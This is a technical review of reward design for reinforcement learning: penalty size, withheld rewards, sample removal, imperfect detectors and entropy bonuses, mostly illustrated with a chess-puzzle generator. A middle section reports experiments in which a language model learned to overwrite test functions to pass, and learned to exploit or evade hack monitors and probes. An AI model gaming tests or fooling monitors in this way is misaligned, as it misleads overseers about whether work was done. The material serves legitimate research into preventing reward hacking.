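Subtracting 0.335 per violation gives a violation rate of exactly 5%, but subtracting 0.3 gives 6.9% and subtracting 1 gives 0.007%. If the penalty applies only to the average rate's excess over the limit, any $\kappa$ above 0.335 gives 5%, because the penalty is zero once the rate is within the limit. A large enough $\kappa$ also keeps the rate at 5% despite some change in the other reward. At $w=2$ the multiplier rises to 0.835, so $\kappa=1$ still gives 5%, but $\kappa=0.5$ would give 60%.

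If the reference model ever breaks the rule, no finite penalty is exact when the permitted rate is zero. As the permitted rate approaches zero, the logarithm in the formula goes to minus infinity and the multiplier goes to plus infinity, because the KL penalty rises more and more steeply as the last violations are removed.

The theorems also assume a convex problem, in which the optimiser can't get stuck at a poor local solution, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) warn in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that when the penalty weight is small, the gradient of the main objective can push the solution outside the limit. They alternate ordinary updates with steps that only reduce the violation until the solution is back within the limit.

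A penalty can also restrict the policy more than the constraint requires. A barrier penalty starts to grow before the policy reaches the limit. Milosevic and colleagues explain that this changes which policy is optimal and can reduce the reward even when no violation has occurred.

### The cost of a very large penalty

Setting $\lambda$ far above any plausible gain affects training even on outputs that obey the rule, although in theory it only pushes the violation rate closer to zero. A large $\lambda$ is appealing because nobody knows $\Delta$ in advance.

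Suppose the penalty is 100, the puzzle reward is 0 or 1, and 1% of boards break the rule. About 53% of batches of 64 boards contain no violation, so the penalty has no effect on them. If a batch contains one violation, it lowers the batch mean by about 1.6. Every compliant board then gets a positive advantage, even if it failed as a puzzle, so the update makes the failed boards in that batch more likely. These effects average out over many batches, but they make each update noisy. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, which is about 12 in such a batch, the difference in advantage between a good puzzle and a failed one shrinks from 1 to about 0.08.

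Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, found that a larger penalty can increase violations. They trained a small transformer to control a simulated hybrid vehicle whose battery had to end a 3,605-step trip between 54.8% and 55.2% charged. The penalty weight was adaptive, but it stayed near its maximum in the main runs, so varying the maximum was close to varying a fixed penalty. Late in training, 39.8% of trips met the requirement with a maximum of 100, 79.7% with 350, and 49.2% with 1,000.

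The researchers attribute the decline to noisy gradients, though the sweep doesn't rule out other causes. They also ran the sweep with only one random seed. At a setting of 350, four seeds ranged from 66.9% to 84.0%, so the drop to 49.2% looks larger than ordinary variation between runs, but the variation between runs at 1,000 is unknown.

In the same study, Rownak and colleagues found a similar problem with a flat bonus for meeting the requirement, which they added after normalising the advantages. A bonus of 0.5 worked, but at 1.0 the policy collapsed. They explain that the larger bonus dominated the ranking of trips within a batch, so the training signal depended little on how well the vehicle had driven.

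A large penalty can also discourage exploration. If a policy learns early that a region is dangerous, it stops producing outputs there and never discovers the good ones. *CSPO* lists overly conservative behaviour alongside noisy gradients as a consequence of large penalty weights. Outputs just inside the limit are the most likely to be suppressed because they resemble violations. Heavily penalizing surplus queens can make permitted ones rarer too, since both use the same letter. The model could then satisfy the piece limit by composing mostly endgames without queens, and its low violation rate would not reveal the problem.

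### Experiments on penalty size

Work on video games had already shown that penalties are hard to choose by hand. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a goal while obeying up to three rules: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried every combination of seven penalty weights per rule, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

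With only the marker rule, all seven runs obeyed it and many also reached the goal reliably. With the lava rule added, only 2 of 49 runs obeyed both rules and performed well. With all three rules, none of the 343 runs did. Weights that were too low had no effect, and weights that were too high distracted the agent from its goal. A finer grid might have found a combination that worked, but even with seven values per rule, each new rule multiplies the number of runs by seven.

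A penalty that works for one model may fail for a more capable one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for simulated tasks in traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and trained agents with networks of different sizes on them. With five of the rewards, agents with larger networks did worse on the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

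Four of the nine flawed rewards had the right terms but gave one of them too little weight, which is the closest match to an undersized penalty. Of these four, only a traffic reward that penalized lane changes too lightly led to a lower true reward as the networks grew, and the drop was sudden. In the Atari game, where the reward penalized jerky movement too lightly, a larger network did no harm, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

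Pan and colleagues didn't vary the size of the penalty, so their results don't test the odds formula directly. But they suggest that $\Delta$ depends on the agent as well as the task, since a stronger agent may find a way of breaking a rule that earns more reward. In the formula, doubling $\Delta$ has the same effect as doubling $w$, so a steady improvement in capability could raise the violation rate from 7% to 92% with the penalty unchanged. That would look like a sudden shift, although nobody has shown that this mechanism caused the shifts in the traffic simulation.

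The clearest test on language models used a penalty for wrong answers rather than for breaking a structural rule. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave models a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, and trained a separate model for each value of $\lambda$. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics from the MATH dataset.

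| Penalty | Wrong answers, puzzles | Wrong answers, MATH | Correct answers, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 15% | 11.4% | about 89% |
| 1 | under 2% | 6.25% | 87.6% |
| 10 | under 1% | 2.75% | about 63% |
| 20 | none: the model always abstains | not tested | not tested |

On MATH, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced correct answers by about one percentage point. Over the whole range from 0 to 10, however, the model lost about three correct answers for each wrong answer it avoided, because it withheld many answers that would have been right.

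Training the puzzle model with a penalty of 20 failed to find a much better policy that was available. Always abstaining earns 0, but when Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model trained with a penalty of 10 as if the penalty were 20, it earned 0.559 per puzzle. That model nearly got stuck abstaining too. Around step 80 it abstained on 97% of easy puzzles, but the rate fell back to 10% by step 300.

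If a policy abstains on every sampled output, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the policy can't learn to stop abstaining. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse and notes that several other papers report an "abstention trap" or vanishing gradients as practical obstacles.

The sweep didn't completely isolate $\lambda$, because the penalty for badly formatted answers was half of $\lambda$ and changed with it, and the run without a penalty needed slightly different settings. Still, the large fall in wrong answers is hard to explain by anything other than the penalty. The penalty also had to be part of training. When the researchers only described penalties of up to 100 in the prompt, eleven existing models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost never abstained.

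The share of wrong answers on MATH falls more slowly than the simple odds formula predicts. If every unit of penalty had reduced the odds of a wrong answer as much as the first unit did, a penalty of 10 would have left about 0.02% of answers wrong, not 2.75%. A likely reason is that the model can't detect all of its mistakes, and a penalty has little effect on a wrong answer that seems certain to be right. A surplus queen, however, is visible in the output, so a penalty might work better on piece counts than on wrong answers. This experiment can't confirm that.

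There is less evidence on the other terms of the formula. Dierking and colleagues studied the KL penalty, though they measured opinions rather than rule violations. They varied its strength while training models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. With a weaker KL penalty, the models favoured the trained side more strongly and became harder to steer to the other, which fits the role of $\beta$.

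*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in clinical settings, comes closer to a structural rule. It subtracts 5 from an agent's reward for a forbidden step, such as treating a patient before making a diagnosis, and weights a correct diagnosis at 5 and the treatment score at 3. The researchers tried several reward weights but report each training method only at its best combination, so the results don't show how the weights affect violations.

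None of these language-model experiments counts violations of a structural rule while holding the penalty constant and raising the weight on the other objective. Feng and colleagues didn't run that test on the chess generator either. If the formula holds, the log-odds of a violation should rise linearly with $w$, with slope $\Delta/\beta$. An upward bend would suggest that some violations raise the other objective much more than others.

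## Withholding the reward or removing the sample

When designers withhold the reward, a rule-breaking output gets zero whatever it would have earned otherwise, so they don't have to guess how large a fixed penalty should be. But an ordinary failure also gets zero, so the training signal against violations may be weak.

### What a zero teaches the policy

We can estimate how weak this signal is from the rates that Feng and colleagues published for their chess generator. The advantages below are calculated from those rates, not measured, and assume that the baseline is the average reward of the policy's own boards.

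Before reinforcement learning, 0.22% of boards qualified as puzzles and earned 1, while 0.93% were illegal and earned −2. Nearly everything else earned 0, so the average reward was

$$\bar{R} = 0.0022 \times 1 + 0.0093 \times (-2) \approx -0.016$$

A legal board with a surplus queen earns 0, which is slightly above this average, so the first updates make it slightly *more* likely. Later in training, 2.5% of boards qualified. Assuming only 0.1% of boards were illegal by then, the average reward was about +0.023.

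| Board | Reward | Advantage at the start | Advantage later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifies, within the piece limit | 1 | +1.016 | +0.977 |
| Legal but dull, within the limit | 0 | +0.016 | −0.023 |
| Legal, over the limit | 0 | +0.016 | −0.023 |
| Illegal | −2 | −1.984 | −2.023 |

Once puzzles are more than twice as common as illegal boards, training switches from encouraging surplus pieces to discouraging them, but it discourages an illegal board about 88 times as strongly. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation doesn't change that ratio.

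The two middle rows are identical at both stages, which matters more than the sign. At the optimum under a KL penalty, training changes the odds between two boards only if their rewards differ. The odds between a dull board with three knights and a dull board with two therefore stay as they were in the reference model. Legal boards that earn nothing fell from 98.85% of output to 97.4%, a relative drop of 1.5%. If the share of boards over the limit fell in the same proportion and ended at 5%, it must have started at about 5.1% in the reference model. If it started lower, either something else, such as the entropy bonus, pushed it up, or training stopped far from the optimum.

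By contrast, scoring these boards at −0.1 instead of 0 would reduce a 5% violation rate to about 1.9%, with the $\beta$ of 0.1 from the earlier worked example.

Withholding does have a strong effect on boards that would otherwise qualify, which fits the fall in violations from over 30%.

Several details of the real training run could change these small advantages:

- **The baseline.** Feng and colleagues describe a variant of PPO that estimates advantages from sampled rewards, and several baselines fit that description. If the baseline were the score of one typical board, it would usually be 0, and a zeroed board would get no push at all.
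- **Replayed puzzles.** Each training step adds 16 earlier successes to the batch. If all 16 earn 1 and count towards the average, a batch with 256 new boards would start with an average of +0.043 instead of −0.016. The two effects would cancel at just under 1,000 new boards.
- **The KL penalty.** Suppose the policy writes a third knight five times as often as the reference model did. With a KL coefficient of 0.03, one of the values Feng and colleagues tried, the charge at that token is about $0.03 \times \ln 5 = 0.048$. That is twice the advantage that the withheld reward produces.

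Feng and colleagues didn't test whether the weak signal explains the remaining 5%.

### Leaving the output out of the update

Removing the sample gives the policy no signal about the violation. The four-token example from the beginning shows how this differs from withholding the reward. Each token starts with a probability of 25%, A and D earn a reward of 1, B and C earn 0, and D breaks the rule.

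| Treatment of D | Advantages of A, B, C, D | D after one update | B and C after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | +0.50, −0.50, −0.50, +0.50 | 28.1% | 21.9% |
| Withheld reward | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Fixed penalty of 2 | +1, 0, 0, −1 | 19.2% | 24.6% |
| Sample removal | +0.67, −0.33, −0.33, none | 24.8% | 22.2% |

Withholding the reward treats D, which broke the rule, exactly like B and C, which obeyed it but failed the task. Removing D leaves its probability almost unchanged while training lowers the probabilities of B and C, so the output that broke the rule ends up more likely than a failure that obeyed it. With removal, the policy gets better at the task by learning from the remaining outputs, but it breaks the rule almost as often as before.

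The order of operations also matters. If the program computes the batch average before removing D, D's reward of 1 still raises the average. The three remaining outputs then score below average as a group, so the update lowers their total probability, and D's probability rises to 25.8% even though D contributes nothing to the gradient directly.

In a real model, removal can let violations become more frequent even when the program computes the average correctly. The same letter represents permitted and surplus knights, so rewarding a successful board can make a third knight more likely in other positions. Training on boards with three knights counteracts this effect if their reward is withheld or they are penalized, but removal excludes those boards from training.

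When a detector wrongly flags a good output, removing the output does less harm than penalizing it. Removal wastes one sample, whereas a penalty trains the policy to avoid something it should have learned.

### Detectors that make mistakes

A program can count chess pieces without error, but many rules depend on a classifier or a language model that judges the output. Suppose such a detector misses a share $m$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of outputs that obey the rule. With withheld reward, a successful output that obeys the rule earns $1-f$ on average, and an equally successful one that breaks it earns $m$. The gap between them is

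$$J = 1 - f - m$$

The same quantity appears in work on imperfect answer checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of that work, explains that a checker's errors scale the learning signal by $J$. If $J$ is zero, the policy learns nothing from the checker, and if $J$ is negative, it learns the opposite of what the designer intended. A fixed penalty $\lambda$ has an effective value of $\lambda J$, so a detector with $J = 0.5$ requires twice the penalty that a perfect one would.

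When successes are rare, withholding the reward works only if the detector misses few violations. At the later chess average of 0.023, training makes rule-breaking boards that would otherwise qualify more likely whenever the detector misses more than 2.3% of them. If detected boards earned −2 and the average stayed the same, the detector could miss up to 67% before that happened, but each false alarm would then lower a good puzzle's reward by 3 points instead of 1.

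Removal is even more fragile, because the violations the detector misses keep their full reward. Suppose 200 of 256 outputs break the rule and the detector catches 95% of the violations. Only 66 outputs remain in the batch, and 10 are violations. If one in forty of the compliant outputs succeeds, the missed violations outnumber the legitimate successes by about seven to one.

These formulas treat errors as random. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. In one of those studies, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. The language model Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%.

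A policy can learn to exploit a checker's errors when they follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the checker approved wrong answers if they contained the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% with a clean checker to 0.6% with the flawed one. The model did not exploit a flaw that earned a reward only half the time. When a trusted checker was used at every tenth step, learning was delayed rather than permanently stalled, but preventing a collapse required a trusted checker at every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the phrase that had fooled the flawed checker.

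False alarms do a different kind of harm, because a rule detector that wrongly withholds rewards deprives the model of a learning signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes the same effect in mathematics, where brittle checkers mark many valid answers wrong.

### Penalties and screening in coding experiments

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared penalties with sample removal, which they call screening. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on medium and hard programming problems. A solution earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests. The environment had a loophole that let the model replace the real test function with one it wrote itself. A response counted as a hack if it passed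 the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

Each configuration was trained for 400 steps with ten random seeds. A run counted as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct answers or correct answers nearly disappeared. Without any intervention, every run on the standard problems counted as hacking.

Wong and colleagues usually set the penalty equal to the reward for passing the tests. This amounted to withholding the reward, since a detected hack earned 0.5, the same as a wrong answer that compiled. To study detector errors separately, they also simulated monitors by reversing a random share of correct verdicts. They calculated that, with a 90% accurate monitor, the expected reward was 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, given that the model solved about 35% of problems when hacking began to rise sharply. The same calculation can be done for other accuracies and for problems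 the model can't solve.

| Monitor accuracy | Hack | Honest attempt, 35% solved | Honest attempt, none solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 3.5 | 1.55 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.05 | −1.0 |

With a monitor that guesses at random, hacking earns 1.95 more reward on average than an honest attempt, the same gap as with no monitor, because the monitor penalizes both equally. Honest attempts earn more on average only if the monitor is more than 82.5% accurate. On a problem the model never solves, even a perfect monitor only makes hacking no better than failing, and with a 90% accurate monitor hacking still earns more than failing.

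Without monitoring, the model hacked in 60% of runs on an easier problem set, compared with 100% on the standard set, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Easier problems may have helped because training compares answers to the same problem, so a correct answer in the group gives the model something better than a hack to learn from. At most one board in forty gave the chess generator such an example.

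Wong and colleagues also tested two realistic monitors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a language model acting as a judge. When either was used to apply a simple penalty, the model still hacked in most runs. Coding performance ended slightly above the untrained model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe, both well short of that of a model trained without the loophole. Simulated monitors of equal or lower accuracy did as well or better. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to patterns in the realistic monitors' errors, which the model learned to exploit.

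The probe's penalty was probably too small even before the model adapted. On test responses from the coding task, the probe caught 51% of hacks and flagged 9.6% of other responses, so its $J$ was about 0.41. With a penalty of 3, the effective penalty was therefore 1.24, well below the 1.95 gained by hacking. A lower threshold caught 88% of hacks but flagged 40% of other responses, which raises the effective penalty only to 1.45. Doubling the penalty as well would raise it to 2.9. The results broadly fit these estimates. Light penalties and monitors that caught few hacks did not reduce hacking, while heavier penalties and lower thresholds made it rarer.

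Heavy penalties caused a different failure. When Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score and doubled its weight, the model in 40% of runs degenerated until it gave only incorrect answers.

Screening produced a weaker signal than any of the penalties, and with both monitors, hacking was more common when the signal was weaker. Screening had no benefit with the judge. With the probe, it gave the model less incentive to adapt to the monitor, but some runs still hacked in ways the probe had never been able to detect. Wong and colleagues still recommend screening when the monitor is a probe, because a model that has learned to mislead a probe may also defeat other tools that read its activations.

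Screening may also have left some test replacement in the training data. A response that solved the problem and also replaced the test function counted as correct, so even a perfect hack detector would keep it in the batch. The update would then reinforce replacing the tests along with solving the problem. Penalizing the detected hacks would have worked against this, which removing them can't do.

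In two other tasks, the researchers then combined lower thresholds and easier training data with either a stronger judge or screening with the probe. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the improved probe set-up reduced such answers by 22.4 percentage points, to the rate seen without the loophole, while accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced them about as much with no loss of accuracy.

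Results varied more when the model wrote short biographies and could get more reward by inventing facts. The improved judge reduced this behavior by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9, and screening made results slightly worse. With the improved judge, the share of supported claims was 0.32, compared with 0.49 after training without the loophole. All of these results come from one small model, so the best choice between screening and penalties could differ for larger models.

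Gupta and Joshi describe a related coding experiment with another small model, Phi-4-mini, in which researchers reduced the advantage of responses whose internal activations suggested a shortcut. The share of hacks fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Correct solutions rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, but hacks were still about twice as common.

### How the chess model passed its diversity filters

Even a detector that makes no mistakes can check the wrong thing. Feng and colleagues found this with the filters meant to stop their chess generator from repeating itself. Without filters and with a small entropy bonus, the model soon wrote the same puzzle over and over, and its average reward rose towards 1.

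A program compared each qualifying board with others in its batch and with a sample of 2,000 puzzles from a store of earlier successes. It measured the distance between two boards by the number of edits needed to turn one text description into the other, which is roughly the number of pieces that differ. A puzzle had to be at least 6 edits away to earn its reward of 1. Otherwise it earned 0. (The printed reward formula would return such a puzzle's original reward of 1, but the accompanying text gives it 0, and the filters would have no effect otherwise.)

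Feng and colleagues first used an entropy filter alone, which slowed the collapse but did not stop it. They then added the board-distance filter, which produced the first run in which both reward and entropy stayed stable. Judging by the training curves, the problem appeared to be solved.

When the researchers looked at the boards, they found many versions of the same puzzle. The model had learned to change pieces that played no part in the solution while keeping the tactic and the winning moves the same. These changes made each board different enough from the others to pass the filter, but a player who had solved one would have learned nothing new from the next.

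Withholding the reward encourages this kind of evasion. An exact copy earns 0, but a copy with a few irrelevant changes earns 1, the same as a new tactic, which is much harder to invent. Surplus pieces may have served the same purpose, since an extra knight in a corner increases the distance between boards.

They responded by comparing solutions as well as boards. With the board, solution and entropy filters together, training remained stable for 5,000 steps, and a high share of samples both qualified as puzzles and passed the filters. The filters also changed which puzzles could earn a reward during training, because each accepted puzzle made similar ones less likely to earn one. When the researchers froze the model and continued sampling, the rate at which it found new puzzles fell toward zero.

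The solution filter is an approximation. The researchers first measured solution distance over the first six moves, but this was too strict for selecting samples during training, so they compared only the first move. As a result, two puzzles that use the same idea can both earn a reward if their first moves differ, and a puzzle with a new idea can lose the reward if it begins with a familiar move.

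## How an entropy bonus can reward rule-breaking

The policy earns the entropy bonus whether or not a board obeys the rule, so withholding the reward from a board with surplus pieces doesn't remove the bonus. The policy has more ways to earn the bonus with crowded boards, so the bonus can encourage violations even when they bring no reward.

### Why training settles on one output

The reward alone does not train the policy to vary its output. A policy earns an average reward of 1 whether it writes the same good puzzle every time or a million different good puzzles.

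Training also tends to drift towards repetition. In the four-token example, A and D both earn a reward of 1. But if a batch happens to contain A, A, B and C, the update raises A from 25% to 31.7% and leaves D at 24.7%. The expected change in a token's logit is its probability times its advantage, so the next update will probably favour A again, by a larger margin.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls the end of this process entropy collapse, in which a small set of tokens has most of the probability. It identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause. *UloRL* (2025) narrows the cause to tokens in rewarded outputs that the model already gives high probability. With those tokens left out of the update, entropy rose instead of falling.

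An entropy bonus works against the drift because an even split between A and D has more entropy than an uneven one. But the bonus also rewards the policy for keeping B and C likely, even though each has zero reward.

### Why a crowded board has more entropy

Consider a policy that fills each of the 64 squares independently, with one token per square. A square is occupied with probability $p$, and the 12 piece types (six for each side) are equally likely. The entropy per square is

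$$H(p) = -(1-p)\ln(1-p) - p\ln\frac{p}{12}$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. There is only one way to write an empty square but 12 ways to write an occupied one, so filling squares creates more uncertainty for the bonus to reward.

The table also includes a more realistic mix, with the same proportions as a full chess set, where half the pieces are pawns.

| Squares occupied | Mix of pieces | Average pieces | Entropy per square | Chance of two or more white queens |
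|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full set | 12.8 | 0.93 | 6% |
| 20% | Even | 12.8 | 1.00 | 29% |
| 50% | Full set | 32 | 1.78 | 26% |
| 50% | Even | 32 | 1.94 | 75% |
| 92% | Even | 59 | 2.56 | 96% |

With an even mix of pieces, increasing their number from 12.8 to 32 nearly doubles the entropy. One more piece adds about 3.8 nats to the whole board at 12.8 pieces and about 2.5 nats at 32, and the gain reaches zero at 59. Replacing pawns with queens and knights also raises the entropy, without adding any pieces, and makes a second white queen much more likely.

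The entropy bonus depends on how unpredictable the placement of pieces is, so a crowded board doesn't earn it by itself. For example, the starting position of a chess game has 32 pieces, but a policy that always writes it has zero entropy. A real generator conditions each square on the earlier ones, which makes many squares more predictable, so its entropy isn't directly comparable with these figures.

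### How the bonus changes the best policy

With an entropy bonus of weight $\gamma$ next to a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, both computed over whole outputs, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\; e^{R(y)/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

Without the bonus, the exponent on the reference model is 1 and the optimum is the same as before. The bonus lowers the exponent below 1, which flattens the reference model's distribution. Boards the reference model rarely writes become more likely relative to boards it often writes, even if they all earn the same reward.

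Suppose 1% of the reference model's boards exceed the piece limit and every board earns 0. For simplicity, assume that all boards over the limit are equally likely under the reference model, and that all boards within the limit are as likely as each other. The violation rate at the optimum then depends on the number of distinct boards in each group.

| KL weight | Entropy weight | Exponent | Rate, equal numbers of boards | Rate, 100 times as many over the limit |
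|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 24% | 91% |

In the second row, which has as many boards over the limit as within it, each board over the limit is initially 99 times less likely than each board within it. The exponent of 0.5 reduces that factor to about 10.

Withholding the reward changes nothing in this table because these boards already earn 0, but a fixed penalty would work. To bring the rate back to 1%, the penalty must equal $\gamma$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the reference model's probability for a typical board within the limit to its probability for a typical board over it. With $\gamma = 0.03$, the penalty is 0.14 if violating and compliant boards are equally numerous and 0.28 if violating boards outnumber compliant ones by 100 to 1. The KL weight doesn't affect these values. The real ratio of violating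 to compliant boards is unknown. Far more arrangements of pieces exceed the limit than obey it, but the reference model gives almost all of them a negligible probability.

This argument holds only if the bonus is separate from the reward. Selkee and colleagues put the bonus in the training loss, so setting a board's reward to zero doesn't remove it. Feng and colleagues are less consistent, calling it an "entropy loss" in one caption but once referring to entropy as a component of the reward. If their piece rule also removed the bonus for a board over the limit, there would have been less incentive to add surplus pieces than the table suggests.

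### Entropy and KL settings in the chess generator

Feng and colleagues first trained their generator with the puzzle reward and an entropy bonus, before adding the filters and the piece rule. With coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02, the generator collapsed onto a single qualifying puzzle after several hundred steps. Later in training it stopped producing even that puzzle, and most of its output was illegal.

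With a coefficient of 0.04, entropy stayed high and the model crowded its boards or packed pieces into dense clusters, although the average reward never exceeded 0. Few of these boards earned puzzle rewards, so the reward is unlikely to explain the crowding. The run is therefore the paper's best evidence that the entropy bonus can cause crowding on its own. Feng and colleagues show an example board but don't give a violation rate for the run. A more direct test would raise only the entropy coefficient and count surplus pieces on boards that fail as puzzles.

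It is a little surprising that the model didn't also collapse at a bonus weight of 0.04. If the bonus is an average over tokens, like the entropy in the paper's filter, the most random policy over 31 tokens would earn a bonus of only $0.04 \times \ln 31 \approx 0.14$, while repeating one good puzzle would earn 1. The crowded boards would then be a poor solution that training reached first, plausibly because only 0.22% of the initial boards earned the puzzle reward, whereas the bonus applied to all of them. If the bonus is instead a sum over all 77 tokens, it could outweigh the puzzle reward, and producing crowded boards could be close to the best policy.

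In later experiments, Feng and colleagues combined a bonus of 0.03 with the filters and a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, entropy rose above 1.0, the level at which the model had written unrealistic boards. A coefficient of 0.03 kept entropy lower and made such boards less common. These are the last two settings in the table above. The direction of the change agrees with the formula, but the paper reports no violation rates against which to check the formula's predicted numbers. Seeding the store of earlier successes with about 100,000 good Lichess puzzles also kept the model closer to the reference model.

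The KL penalty can also slow collapse, even without the filters. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites similar findings for language models. The penalty can therefore counter both repetition and crowding, but it also limits what the model can learn. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of maths and coding models, a KL coefficient of 0.001 pulled the model back towards the reference model in the second stage of training, and its maths scores stopped improving. The developers removed the penalty.

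### Requiring a minimum entropy

Feng and colleagues' entropy filter, which withholds the reward from low-entropy puzzles, worked best with a threshold of 0.6. A puzzle that passes every other test receives 0 at an entropy of 0.5, and 1 at an entropy of 0.7, 1.0 or 1.9. A board that fails as a puzzle gains nothing from the filter, whatever its entropy.

Once entropy is safely above 0.6, the filter no longer gives the policy a reason to add pieces, but the entropy bonus keeps growing. With a coefficient of 0.04 and averaging over tokens, raising entropy from 1.0 to 1.9 nats increases the bonus by 0.036, on failed boards as well as good ones.

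Surplus pieces can still help a board that falls below the threshold. If a good puzzle has an entropy of 0.55, a third knight in an unpredictable place might raise it above 0.6 and change the reward from 0 to 1. The piece rule removes that gain by giving the board a reward of 0 for the extra knight. The filter is also weaker than the bonus in one respect, because it affects only boards that would otherwise earn a reward.

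### Two diffusion runs with different bonuses

Selkee and colleagues trained their diffusion model twice, with very different coefficients. Among boards with a unique solution, each distance below is the average distance from an output to the most similar other output. The distances compare both boards and winning moves, as the earlier filters did.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Main run | Second run |
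|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | – | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Entropy coefficient | – | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Board distance | 11.70 | 12.12 | 15.15 |
| Solution distance | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Illegal boards | 1.04% | 0.06% | 0.24% |
| Step of the saved model | – | 20,000 | 3,500 |

The second run had a much larger entropy bonus, and its boards differed more from each other while their solutions became more alike. Selkee and colleagues attribute the larger board distance to the bonus, which is plausible because entropy counts every token equally, whether it determines the solution or describes a pawn that doesn't affect it.

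The larger bonus didn't prevent collapse. In the second run, the board distance began to fall rapidly after 3,000 steps, and the solution distance dropped sharply after 4,500. The main run went on for 25,000 steps without clear signs of collapse.

The two runs differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the coefficients. In the main run, the researchers supplied randomly chosen parts of the winning move and had the model build a board around them, which forced it to vary its solutions. They credit this with preventing collapse. That run also had a filter on the opponent's replies, a different reward formula and a hand-written distribution of themes. The second run took its themes from the Lichess data and had a low-entropy filter, which the main run lacked.

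Both runs improved legality even with an entropy coefficient of 0.2, though neither has a published violation rate for the piece limit. An illegal board earned −2, so any entropy bonus it gained had to offset that penalty. A failed puzzle incurred no such penalty for surplus pieces. The larger KL penalty may also have helped keep boards legal.

### Fixed and adaptive coefficients in language models

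Language-model researchers have had similar trouble finding a coefficient that works. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* reports that none of five fixed values kept entropy stable in a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through one stage of training. With 0.0001, entropy kept falling towards zero. With 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually rose sharply and the model broke down, sooner with larger coefficients.

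The right coefficient also depends on the data. The developers ran the same configuration, with a coefficient of 0.001, on two sets of maths problems, and entropy fell steadily on one and rose steadily on the other. The right coefficient can also change during a run. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), entropy was stable under a constant coefficient until about step 200, then began to swing widely while performance levelled off.

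The Skywork method uses an adaptive coefficient to adjust the entropy bonus during training. The coefficient starts at 0, rises by 0.005 after every step in which entropy is below a target of 0.2, and falls by the same amount when entropy is above it. The method also turns off the bonus while entropy exceeds the target. Like the chess generator's filter, it sets a minimum and gives no reward for exceeding it, although it measures the policy's average entropy rather than the entropy of each output.

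Other versions differ mainly in how they choose the target. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* raises the coefficient when entropy falls below a lower bound and reduces it when entropy rises above an upper bound. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) sets the target as a fraction of the model's initial entropy, because initial entropy varies a lot between models and datasets. It applies the bonus only to questions the model usually gets wrong.

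The Skywork developers tested their method on a run that had collapsed because it made four updates from each batch of outputs. The adaptive coefficient prevented the collapse and improved test scores, but entropy remained unstable. They suspect that the bonus was raising the probability of many unintended tokens because it covers the whole vocabulary. They advise against the method when each batch is used for many updates. Feng and colleagues also found that four passes over each batch made the chess generator's reward highly unstable, so they used only one.

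Language models may not need the bonus. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* points to strong results both with and without it.

### Effects on valid output

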